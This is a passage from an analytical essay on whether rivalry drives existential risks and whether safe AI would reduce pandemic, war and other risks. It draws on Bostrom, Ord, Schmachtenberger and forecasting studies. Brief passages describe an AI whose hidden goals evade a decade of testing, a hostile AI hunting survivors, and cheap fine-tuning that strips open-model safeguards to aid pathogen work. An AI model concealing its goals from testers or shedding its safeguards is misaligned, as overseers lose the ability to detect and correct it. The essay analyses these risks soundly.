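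They want researchers to look for common drivers of these components, which seems to support premise 4. But they also argue against the belief that technological progress is unstoppable, including the version in which military and economic competition forces the development of strategically useful technologies. Schmachtenberger relies on almost exactly that version. As a counterexample, they cite weather modification, which the United States used during the Vietnam War to extend the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses and seems to have curtailed further research.

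If danger is rivalry multiplied by technology, as Schmachtenberger says, then restraining the technology should reduce the danger just as ending the rivalry would. Weather modification is a modest precedent, since AI could bring far more money and military power, but it shows that rivals can sometimes agree to leave a technology alone.

These writers therefore disagree about what would have to change. Schmachtenberger thinks it is rivalry itself. Bostrom could leave much of that rivalry in place if policing and global governance were strong enough. Cremer and Kemp worry that an authoritarian state would take over the surveillance he has in mind, and they want more democratic control over which risks people take. Alexander mostly emphasizes coordination. They agree that individual wickedness explains too little, but they don't agree on a single cause.

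### Seven cases

The claim that rivalry generates the risks could mean that no catastrophe would happen without it, or that ending rivalry would prevent them all. The table tests both readings.

| Case | Is competition necessary? | Would ending it suffice? | Technical problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI race | For the race, but not for the catastrophe | No | Making AI systems do what people intend |
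| Misaligned AI from a cautious sole developer | No | No | Finding faults that tests miss |
| Engineered pandemic | Usually for a state's weapon, but not for a cult's | No | Rapid detection, vaccines and treatments |
| Laboratory accident | No | No | Containing pathogens |
| Nuclear war by false alarm | Yes | Largely, if the weapons go too | Reliable warnings and safe disarmament |
| Climate change | No | No | Cheap energy without emissions |
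| Asteroid | No | No | Detection and deflection |

Rivalry explains the haste in an AI race well. Without it, developers could spend years on tests that they now skip. But even with those extra years, they might not solve the technical problem.

A laboratory with no competitors and a sincere fear of catastrophe could still release a dangerous AI system. It might test the system for ten years and find nothing wrong, even though the system's goals differ from what the tests suggested. Castle Bravo, a nuclear test in 1954, shows how experts can make this kind of mistake. Bostrom recounts that the physicists expected a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that the isotope lithium-7 would not contribute to the reaction. The test was part of an arms race, but the physicists could have made the same error without one. Another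 year of work would have helped only if somebody had questioned that assumption.

A defender of premise 4 might say that a developer with no rivals would never take the risk. A thought experiment by Bostrom partly supports this. Suppose the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would presumably have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

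Rivalry can therefore make people gamble on a danger they know about, but it doesn't explain why they overlook one. If rivalry ended, the remaining AI catastrophes would mostly be ones that developers failed to foresee, or risked because they badly wanted the benefits, such as cures for diseases. The most important question about premise 4 is probably how much AI risk comes from known gambles and how much from unforeseen failures, and nobody has a good way to measure this.

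Whether pandemics fit this idea depends largely on who makes the pathogen. States build biological weapons mainly because of other states. But Bostrom imagines a technology that lets five semi-skilled people make an agent capable of killing billions within a year. He thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years after that, and points out that both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological and nuclear weapons. A group that wants to kill everyone isn't after anything that cooperation between states or companies could give it.

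Laboratory accidents are similar. Scientists in a hurry to publish before their competitors may take less care. But a united world would still study dangerous pathogens to make vaccines, and its laboratory staff would sometimes make mistakes.

Nuclear war by false alarm is the best example in support of Schmachtenberger's idea. A faulty warning is so dangerous only because each side believes the other might attack and keeps weapons ready to strike back. Without the rivalry, neither side would have much reason to keep its weapons ready, or to have them at all.

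Yet the superpowers reduced this danger while they were still enemies. According to Bostrom, American war plans before the mid-1960s leaned much more towards a pre-emptive strike in a crisis than later plans did. By the mid-1960s, both sides had weapons that could survive an attack, especially missiles on submarines, so neither had to strike first to avoid losing everything. Some of the methods created new dangers. For example, the United States briefly kept nuclear bombers in the air at all times, which increased the risk of accidents. But overall the danger fell because the technology changed, while the hostility remained.

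Climate change fits this idea less well than it seems to. On The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger contrasted it with damage to the ozone layer. Governments could deal with the chemicals responsible because only a few products needed them, whereas every industry needs energy. A country that charged the full environmental cost of oil would fall behind the others, so none does. Hagens replied that Germany was importing coal and felling old forests to keep its industries running, and that Brazil clears rainforest for its own economic reasons. Schmachtenberger answered that a country whose economy lags also loses power in the world.

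That is a reasonable answer, but a world without rival states might also burn coal because it was cheap. Cheap clean energy would largely solve the problem even if states kept competing, and companies would then compete to sell it. Schmachtenberger warns that greater efficiency can raise total consumption, because cheaper energy opens up new uses. This is a serious objection to more efficient coal plants, but it matters much less for energy that produces no emissions. Greater use of that energy could still damage nature in other ways.

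Asteroids have nothing to do with rivalry, but this exception weakens the theory only slightly because natural risks are so small. The cautious developer is a much more serious exception, since AI is the largest single risk in Ord's estimates and in the forecasts of extinction.

### How much a common cause explains

A cause can be important without being necessary. Smoking causes most cases of lung cancer, even though some people who never smoke get it. Rivalry's importance likewise depends on how much of the risk would disappear without it, which also affects how strongly the risks are correlated.

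Suppose there is an even chance that this century will be highly competitive or mostly cooperative. If it is competitive, AI risk is 35 per cent and all other risks come to 17.5 per cent. If it is cooperative, they are 5 and 2.5 per cent. The averages are 20 and 10 per cent, as in the earlier example of two independent risks. The risks are independent within each kind of century too, but they are correlated overall, because a competitive century raises both. If p is the chance of a competitive century, the chance that both catastrophes would occur exceeds the product of the averages by

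p(1 − p) × (0.35 − 0.05) × (0.175 − 0.025)

With p at one half, this comes to 1.1 percentage points. Removing AI risk then raises the chance of survival from 73.1 to 90 per cent, a gain of 16.9 points, compared with 18 if the risks were independent. Guaranteeing a cooperative century raises it to 92.6 per cent, a gain of 19.5 points. In this example, the common cause is a slightly better target than AI if both tasks are equally feasible.

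The result changes if rivalry has a weaker effect. Suppose the risks are 22 and 11 per cent in a competitive century, and 18 and 9 per cent in a cooperative one. The averages are the same as before and the risks still have a common cause, but guaranteeing cooperation now gains only 2.6 percentage points, compared with 18 for removing AI risk. Premise 4 can be true in both examples, so it can't by itself show that the common cause is the better target.

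If a competitive century is certain, p is 1 and the formula gives no correlation between the risks. Rivalry then raises both risks in every possible future, so one catastrophe is no more likely in futures that contain the other. But this is also when ending the rivalry helps most. With the figures from the first example, it raises the chance of survival from 53.6 to 92.6 per cent, a gain of 39 points, compared with 29 for removing AI risk. Schmachtenberger thinks the generators are already at work everywhere, so his theory does not require the risks to be correlated.

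Correlation would not prove him right either, because it can also arise when one catastrophe triggers another. The tournament found that people who gave high figures for AI also gave high figures for pathogens, but this is even weaker evidence because it concerns opinions.

### Could anything refute the theory?

Almost any disaster can be redescribed as the result of rivalry. A terrorist is in a win-lose game with society, a careless scientist is competing for prestige, and a cautious AI developer is racing against disease. If all of these count, no catastrophe could be evidence against the theory, and the theory would be no help in deciding what to change. Boeree says on Clearer Thinking that people disagree about whether Moloch applies to a system with only one party, and that she prefers to define it around competing agents. Her definition is more useful, but under it several of the seven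 cases have little to do with Moloch.

The word "inevitable" causes a similar problem. A prediction with no date can survive any number of peaceful centuries.

Schmachtenberger's comparison of the ozone layer with the climate is easier to test. It implies that rival states can fix a problem confined to one industry, but not one that involves the whole economy. If the world's emissions fell close to zero while countries competed as hard as they do now, that would be strong evidence against that claim.

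Even if the theory is right, the common cause may not be the best place to intervene. All house fires need oxygen, for example, but removing it from the air isn't a practical way to prevent them. Missile submarines and substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals each dealt with one danger without reducing rivalry. Schmachtenberger's best reply is that people will have to find a new fix for every new danger, and will one day fail to find one in time. The strength of that reply depends on how quickly new dangers appear and how often old ones go away.

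Schmachtenberger doesn't deny that competition also has benefits. He says on The Great Simplification that nobody wants to go back to a world without painkillers, and that profit partly measures real production. Bostrom regards the overall effect of invention so far as overwhelmingly positive. Past benefits can't show that the next invention will be beneficial, but competition helped to pay for medicine and for much of the science that makes people safer. Rivals also have a reason to look for faults in each other's work. A sole AI developer would be under less pressure to hurry, but no competitor would be trying to show that its system was unsafe. In a world with no rivals at all, a single group might hold all the power, a danger that Schmachtenberger recognises in world government.

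A temporary safeguard can prevent a harm, rather than only delay it, if it lasts until the underlying vulnerability closes. Bostrom notes that a vulnerability can close, for instance when protective technology makes an attack unlikely to do unacceptable damage. Temporary safeguards won't be enough for every danger. Bostrom thinks there may never be a protective technology against nuclear weapons, in which case the world would remain vulnerable unless its institutions changed.

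But changing those institutions would also take time, presumably decades at least for social change on the scale Schmachtenberger wants. In the doubling example, a safeguard that removed 90 per cent of the harm gained 66 years. Someone who fully accepts his theory has a strong reason to want those years, because they may be the only time anyone has to change the generators.

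## Whether solving AI would reduce the other risks

Premise 2 is that AI-focused work leaves the other existential risks in place. Many people who work on AI reject it because they expect that advanced AI, if it does what people intend, will help prevent pandemics, wars and accidents with new technologies. If they are right, solving AI would reduce the other risks too, and the argument for moving effort elsewhere would be much weaker.

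The value of removing AI risk depends heavily on whether safe AI would reduce the other risks. In the earlier example, AI risk is 20 per cent and the risk from everything else is 90 per cent. If the other risk stays the same whatever happens with AI, removing AI risk raises the chance of survival from 8 to 10 per cent. But if AI comes first and safe AI would eliminate the other risk, humanity survives whenever it survives AI. Removing AI risk then raises the chance of survival from 80 to 100 per cent, a gain of 20 percentage points instead of 2. Even if safe AI only halved the other risk, the gain would be 11 points.

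### State risks, step risks and the order of arrival

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as some condition does. For example, a planet with no defence against asteroids faces some chance of a disastrous impact every year, so the danger adds up over time. A step risk comes from a single transition and ends when it is over. The creation of superintelligence is a step risk if succeeding once ends the danger.

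The order in which technologies arrive matters because safe superintelligence might also remove other risks. Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He thought somebody would probably build superintelligence eventually, so humanity would have to face its risks in any case. If superintelligence came before advanced nanotechnology, it could help prevent the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it without that help and then face the risks of superintelligence as well.

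Suppose nanotechnology brings a one-off risk of 10 per cent and superintelligence brings a one-off risk of 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has a 72 per cent chance of surviving both. If superintelligence comes first and then makes nanotechnology harmless, the chance is 80 per cent. But if hurrying to build superintelligence raised its risk to 28 per cent, the chance would fall back to 72 per cent. In 2003 Bostrom advised building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but those two aims conflict.

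By 2014 he was warier of speed, arguing that faster progress in computer hardware was probably undesirable, partly because he judged the state risks before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI itself. He still expected superintelligence to virtually eliminate natural risks, through countermeasures or by settling space, and to reduce accidents with new technologies, because it would make fewer mistakes and notice when precautions were needed. Natural risks are so small that nearly all the benefit has to come from reducing human-caused ones. Among those, accidents are easier to prevent than deliberate harm, since nobody is trying to cause them.

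The argument for putting AI first also depends on solving AI reducing the other risks much more than solving them would reduce AI risk. That is plausible for nanotechnology, since reducing its risks would do little to make AI safer, but less so for war. As *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out, worse relations between great powers could increase technological competition and make it harder to coordinate on AI. If so, preventing war would also lower AI risk.

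People could also have AI arrive before other dangerous technologies by slowing those technologies rather than speeding up AI. Bostrom calls the general policy differential technological development, which means delaying technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that lower it. Slowing both AI and the riskiest parts of synthetic biology would give alignment researchers more time without leaving humanity exposed to new pathogens in the meantime.

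### How long it is worth waiting

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares the AI risk that delaying superintelligence would remove with the other risks that delay would add. Its rough guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, it puts the added risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003 points per year of delay, or about 3 points over 1,000 years. A year of research would therefore remove some 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting would add.

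The risk from other new technologies is closer to the risk from AI. Engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and Ord's miscellaneous group together carry a risk of about 8 per cent this century, compared with 10 per cent for AI. The paper treats them as step risks and concludes that speeding up AI might lower total risk if these risks are larger than AI risk or growing.

But an engineered pandemic is hardly a single-step risk, because once people know how to make a dangerous pathogen, somebody could do it in any later year. Spread evenly over the century, all of Ord's non-AI risks come to about 0.09 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of the one point that a year of research is assumed to remove. Waiting therefore looks better under either classification, if the one-point figure is roughly right. That figure is a guess, equivalent to assuming that researchers would solve alignment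 in about 50 years. If most of the useful work can't be done until the dangerous systems exist, an early delay helps much less.

A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), gives a general rule. Let h be the background risk per year, and p the AI risk if people build superintelligence after waiting T years. Then

chance of surviving both = e^(−hT) × (1 − p)

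Each year of waiting lowers the first factor by a proportion h, but raises the second, the chance 1 − p of a safe transition, as safety improves. The best time to stop waiting is when 1 − p is growing at a rate of h a year.

Suppose AI risk is 50 per cent now and halves every ten years. If the background risk is 0.09 per cent a year, the best plan is to wait about 53 years, by which time AI risk has fallen to 1.3 per cent. If it is 1 per cent a year, the best wait is about 20 years, which means accepting an AI risk of nearly 13 per cent.

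The rule assumes that safe superintelligence ends the background risk. If it removed only a fraction c of that risk, each year of waiting would add only c × h of risk, because the rest would continue either way. Premise 2 is therefore an argument for patience, since if safe AI would do nothing about pandemics or war, those risks are no reason to hurry towards it.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *a simple model of agi deployment risk* finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent. It adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even larger risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A technique that halved the danger could persuade such an actor to launch a system they would otherwise hold back.

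Background risk before AI might also be higher than Ord thinks. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, presents Kenzi Amodei's argument for this. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, but nobody has seen any sign of a civilisation spreading among them. Some step between a star's formation and such a civilisation must therefore be extremely hard to pass. If that step lies ahead of humanity, it probably isn't takeover by a space-colonising AI, since the AI's expansion would be visible too. Dangers that come before AI would then deserve more weight.

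Readers of the notes reasonably replied that the hard step may be behind us, perhaps in the origin of cellular life, and that an AI might destroy its makers without ever leaving their planet. The lack of visible alien civilizations has so many possible explanations that it is weak evidence about how long to wait.

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers when to launch superintelligence from the point of view of people who are already alive, and compares it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97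 per cent. If survivors would live only 60 more years, the threshold falls to 33 per cent.

When Bostrom allows for safety research, he often finds that the best policy is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years, because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. But most of the urgency in his model comes from ageing and disease, so the result is little evidence about whether superintelligence should come before other dangerous technologies. A life expectancy of 40 years means a 2.5 per cent risk of death each year, about 28 times the 0.09 per cent implied by Ord's non-AI risks.

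*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not analyse which timing would minimise existential risk. In a forum version of the paper, Bostrom explains that he had planned to do this but put it off to future work that "might never get done". Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who gives great weight to future generations could agree with all of Bostrom's calculations and still want a much longer delay.

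### What safe AI would have to do

A perfectly obedient AI system would reduce the risk of pandemics only if somebody used it for that purpose. How much it could achieve depends on why each danger exists. Some dangers persist because people don't know enough, and others because people know what would help but can't agree on it or can't make everyone comply.

| Danger | What better knowledge could provide | What would still need agreement or enforcement |
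|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | Earlier detection, faster vaccines and treatments | Screening by all suppliers of synthetic DNA, and policing of groups that want to kill |
| War between great powers | More reliable warnings, better ways to verify treaties | A reason for each side to keep its promises |
| Unknown technologies | Predictions of what an invention would do | Stopping people who want to go ahead anyway |

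Knowing the danger was nearly enough to stop work towards mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them, so they could spread unchecked and wipe out many species. According to Nielsen, curiosity-driven scientists were pursuing some basic elements of mirror life until many of them explained the danger in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work. AI that predicted such dangers early could make such successes more common. But few people had much to gain from mirror bacteria, and knowledge may not be enough when the gains are larger. Nine states still have nuclear weapons, although governments have known for decades what these weapons do.

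Better knowledge could even make war more likely. AI that could find every missile submarine, for example, would make a first strike tempting again. Bostrom listed weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power" among the things superintelligence might develop. A state with such weapons could enforce peace, but its rivals would have a reason to attack before the weapons were ready. If the state succeeded, it would have unchecked power over everyone else, which might reduce the risk of war but create a risk of permanent tyranny.

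In a 2026 paper, Bostrom suggests a gentler route, in which aligned superintelligence advises leaders on the consequences of their decisions and helps them coordinate to avoid war. This could prevent wars that start from miscalculation, but it would do less to stop a leader who understands the consequences and still prefers to fight.

Pandemics are a more promising target. A new vaccine or treatment helps no matter who made the pathogen, and rival states don't have to trust each other to use it. But people still have to test, manufacture and distribute what AI designs. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of human-level AI would quickly reduce death rates, because many medical innovations need long clinical trials and then more time to reach enough of the world's population.

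In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought propose deliberately speeding up the useful applications of AI. They recommend tools that help people foresee dangers, tools that help them coordinate, and tools aimed at particular risks. They argue that even a small acceleration could matter if a protective application then arrives before the dangerous one it guards against. Their proposal applies Bostrom's argument about the order of arrival to separate uses of AI, and it avoids his main difficulty because nobody has to build superintelligence sooner.

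Companies will build many of these tools anyway, so the proposal would only make them available sooner. A system that is good at negotiating may also be good at manipulation. But having the tools a few months earlier could be very valuable when both attackers and defenders are about to gain new capabilities.

Much of this work targets pandemics or war, so it is not AI-focused in the sense used here. Preventing an AI catastrophe would make powerful AI available for such work, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone did it or that everyone accepted the results. Premise 2 is too strong if it means that safe AI would leave the other risks unchanged, but much more plausible if it means that safe AI would not automatically remove them.

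### Aligned AI in the hands of rivals

AI could also increase the other risks before it reduces them. Bostrom thinks specialised AI systems might spread the ability to make biological weapons, enable vast swarms of autonomous drones, or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to trigger a major war. If death rates change dramatically around the time human-level AI becomes possible, he expects them to rise.

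If alignment only made each AI system obey its user, two rival states with perfectly obedient systems could still go to war. The world would remain in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", where preventive policing and global governance are weak and actors have diverse motives. Every party would also have more powerful means of doing harm.

Nielsen argues that the problem is hard to avoid because useful and dangerous knowledge are so closely related. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine, materials and electronics, and also to nuclear weapons. Militaries, open-source groups and people who value the truth will want systems with fewer restrictions than consumer products have. Removing the restrictions can also be cheap. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful for producing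 pandemic agents.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with real scientific expertise. Its attacks killed dozens, though the police found enough sarin to kill over four million people, according to the historian Charles Townshend. Nielsen worries that AI could make groups like this much more competent, and that it could quickly uncover cheap ways to destroy civilisation that people might otherwise take centuries to find, or never find.

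The reply Nielsen takes most seriously is that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they arose, through regulation, policing and better technology, and will now have advanced AI to help. He expects this to work well in the short term, but doubts it will handle sudden jumps in capability, which can leave institutions and experts behind. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

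It is unclear whether defenders would keep up with attackers, and the answer may differ between dangers. Far more people want to prevent a pandemic than to cause one, and they have far more money, computing power and laboratories. But their defences have to reach billions of people, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. Even if both sides had equally good AI, the advantage could shift.

### Would the safety last?

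Even if safe AI lowered the other risks, the long-run argument holds only if they stay low. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) concludes that risk will probably not soon fall to a low level and stay there.

If AI cut total risk from 20 per cent per century to 2 per cent, humanity would have an 82 per cent chance of surviving the next ten centuries, but only a 13 per cent chance of surviving the next hundred. In Thorstad's simplest model, even removing all risk for the next N centuries adds only the value of N centuries if risk then returns to its old level.

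Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today can lower risk in the distant future, but superintelligence might be an exception. Bostrom argues that a system whose top goal is to be friendly to people would not deliberately abandon that goal, since doing so would make the goal harder to achieve. Software can also be copied, unlike human founders. But Bostrom's argument applies only to a system with a clearly defined top goal, and the same stability would preserve any mistake in that goal.

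*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how things could go wrong without any AI system disobeying. Economies, states and cultures have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. This dependence gives institutions a reason to look after human interests, in addition to formal controls such as voting. If AI gradually replaces people in all these roles, that reason weakens.

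The process could be hard to stop because the institutions affect one another. A company that replaces its workers gains money it can use to influence laws. A government that no longer depends on taxes from wages has less to fear from its citizens. Any company or country that refuses to use AI falls behind those that use it. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence in this way, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

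One reason to doubt this argument is that governments still serve retired people, who do no paid work, partly because they vote and own property. Another is that people with truly helpful AI could ask it to warn them about what they were losing. The reply is that votes and property rights depend on institutions that would also be changing, and that competition can push people into choices they can see are harmful. The argument is mostly a theory about incentives, since no society has yet been able to do without its people's labour.

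### Is AI safety won once or every time?

The need to succeed every time can apply to successive AI systems as well as to different risks. But if one safe superintelligence could prevent anyone from building a dangerous one, humanity would need to succeed only once. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the first superintelligence might well have no rival and be able to block any attempt to interfere with its main goal. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that the danger from an unaligned superintelligence would probably be low if an aligned one came first.

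Treating AI as a step risk requires the large assumption that one system, or whoever controls it, can stop everybody else from building new ones. Without that power, AI is partly a state risk, because the danger continues for as long as people keep building new systems.

Suppose five developers each release four powerful models a year for ten years. If each of the 200 models had an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the total risk would be 18 per cent. To keep the total at 2 per cent, the risk per model would have to be about one in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic. Developers use similar methods, so a safety technique that works for one model probably works for the next, while a shared flaw could affect them all. Safe models might also stop a dangerous one before it did irreversible harm.

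There are already several developers to worry about. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all build advanced models in the United States, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish capable models with open weights. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Once the weights are published, the developer can't take them back. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall.

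An average gap on general tests may not reflect the gap in dangerous abilities, and it can widen or narrow. But if the gap in dangerous abilities is anywhere near three months, a careful leading developer has very little time to build defences before others have similar systems. Government rules that cover only the leading companies would also have little time to work before developers outside the rules caught up.

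Cheaper hardware increases the number of possible AI developers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* considers a worst case in which anyone could create a superintelligence on a personal computer. Bostrom warns that a long pause could contribute to this if it stopped AI training but not progress in hardware and algorithms. Such a pause would allow more time for safety research but leave many more developers to contend with.

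### What AI has done to biological risk so far

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is the best direct test of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with large language models or with only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic material.

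Only four people with language models (about 5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) completed the whole process. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent. None of these differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

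The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists. But only nine people finished, and a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate, so it is weak evidence that the models made no difference. It also can't show what newer models would do, or how much AI helps people who already have training, which matters because a group like Aum Shinrikyo could recruit scientists.

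Experts had expected a larger effect from future systems. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests soon after the survey indicated that a model already had.

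If the annual risk stays constant at 0.3 per cent, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a century is 26 per cent, rising to 78 per cent if the annual risk is 1.5 per cent. An epidemic of that size would be far from existential, and the laboratory trial is a reason to doubt that good answers on a written test lead to successful experiments. Still, the forecasts contradict the idea that AI and pandemics are separate problems.

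The experts also thought that safeguards could undo most of the increase. Their median estimate fell to 0.4 per cent a year if AI companies kept their models closed and protected them against misuse, and if governments required screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Keeping models closed protects the public only until an open model can do the same things. Screening can still work after that, because it doesn't depend on which model a customer has used.

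## What system-level strategies are and how well they have worked

The priority claim, that work on common causes should rank above AI-focused work, can't be assessed until it comes with a list of tasks. A legislature could require every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen its orders, but nobody would know what a law to "change the generating process" required. Most of the concrete proposals for lowering many risks at once involve one of four strategies.

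| Strategy | How it lowers risk | Where it helps most | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding coordination between rivals | Each side gives up a dangerous advantage because the others verifiably do the same | Arms races, AI races, pollution | Groups outside the agreement, honest mistakes |
| Monitoring and early warning | People notice a new danger while it is still cheap to stop | Pandemics, asteroids, unfamiliar technologies | Fast disasters, and dangers that people see but don't want to stop |
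| Slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones | The defence exists before the weapon does | Engineered pathogens, AI | Weapons that already exist, inventions with hidden dangers |
| Resilience | More people survive a disaster and rebuild | Nuclear winter, eruptions, some pandemics | A hostile AI system that goes on opposing the survivors, permanent tyranny |

Coordination between rivals works when they expect to lose more by cheating than they would gain. Suppose a state would gain g by breaking an agreement, the others would detect the breach with probability d, and the state would lose L if caught. A purely self-interested state complies if d × L is greater than g. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. Negotiators can strengthen a treaty by increasing inspections, raising penalties, or making the forbidden activity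 less useful. These measures don't stop groups outside the treaty, such as a cult, or prevent mistakes by states that comply with it.

Monitoring is the most general strategy, because a team that looks for unfamiliar pathogens in sewage doesn't need to know in advance what it will find. This makes it suitable for unforeseen dangers, to which Ord assigns a one in 30 risk. NASA's asteroid survey shows how well monitoring can work. In 1998 the agency set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and by 2011 it had done so. But nobody can hide an asteroid or profit from its impact, whereas people can hide their work on a lucrative technology and have a financial reason to ignore warnings about it.

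Bostrom's policy of differential technological development calls for speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Slowing is harder, because everyone who might develop a dangerous technique has to hold back, while anyone with money can speed up work on a vaccine. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and in December 2017 it resumed funding them under a new review process. The pause did not cover research funded privately or by other governments.

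Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, doubt that anyone can reliably tell, years or decades ahead, which inventions will be dangerous. They also see no reason why adjusting the speeds of many interlinked technologies should be easier than banning the worst ones. These are good objections to adjusting speeds, but weaker ones to better air filters or faster vaccine production, which would protect people under almost any forecast.

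Resilience reduces the chance that humanity never recovers from a disaster. The existential risk from a disaster is that chance multiplied by the chance that the disaster happens, so halving the chance of never recovering halves the existential risk from every disaster to which the improvement applies. Food is the usual example. The world normally stores enough grain for three or four months, but a nuclear winter could ruin harvests for years. Survivors would have to eat the crops that now feed animals and turn to foods that need little sunlight, such as some seaweeds.

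Such plans help against several disasters, but not the ones Ord considers most likely. His figures for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters add up to about 0.3 percentage points of existential risk this century. A food programme that halved that risk would remove about 0.15 points, whereas he puts the risk from AI at 10 points. Refuges on remote islands would add some protection against pandemics, but little against an AI system that was looking for them.

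### A risk budget for every generation

Ord's constitution for humanity, which would give each generation a shrinking share of a finite risk budget, requires coordination with people who don't exist yet. It would also be demanding. Suppose the budget is 10 percentage points for all time, and each century may use half of what remains. This century gets 5 points, the next gets 2.5, and so on. If everyone obeyed, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord estimates this century's existential risk at one in six, which is more than three times its share and more than the entire budget.

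By the budget's tenth century, the allowance would fall just below one in 10,000, which is roughly Ord's estimate of natural risk. People would then have to prevent asteroid strikes and supervolcanic eruptions to obey the law. Shrinking the allowance more gradually would delay this, but each century's share of a finite budget must eventually fall below any fixed level of risk.

Measuring the risk would become a problem much sooner. Governments can set a budget for carbon emissions because engineers can count tonnes of carbon, but no instrument measures existential risk. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert's estimate of extinction risk was six times the median superforecaster's. A government that wanted to go ahead with a dangerous project could rely on the forecasters with lower estimates. A requirement to publish an independent risk estimate before starting such a project, much as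 builders publish environmental assessments, would be weaker but far more practical.

### Ozone, germs and warheads

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of successful global coordination against an environmental danger. Governments adopted it in September 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it, and the world has since phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers. In 2023 an international scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

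Countries had little to gain by cheating on the Montreal Protocol, because chemical companies could sell substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid the costs of poorer countries that switched. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

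The Montreal Protocol was created to protect the ozone layer, but it later proved useful for limiting climate change too. Some of the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals are safe for the ozone layer but warm the climate. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, members agreed to phase those down as well, using the committees, timetables and fund they already had.

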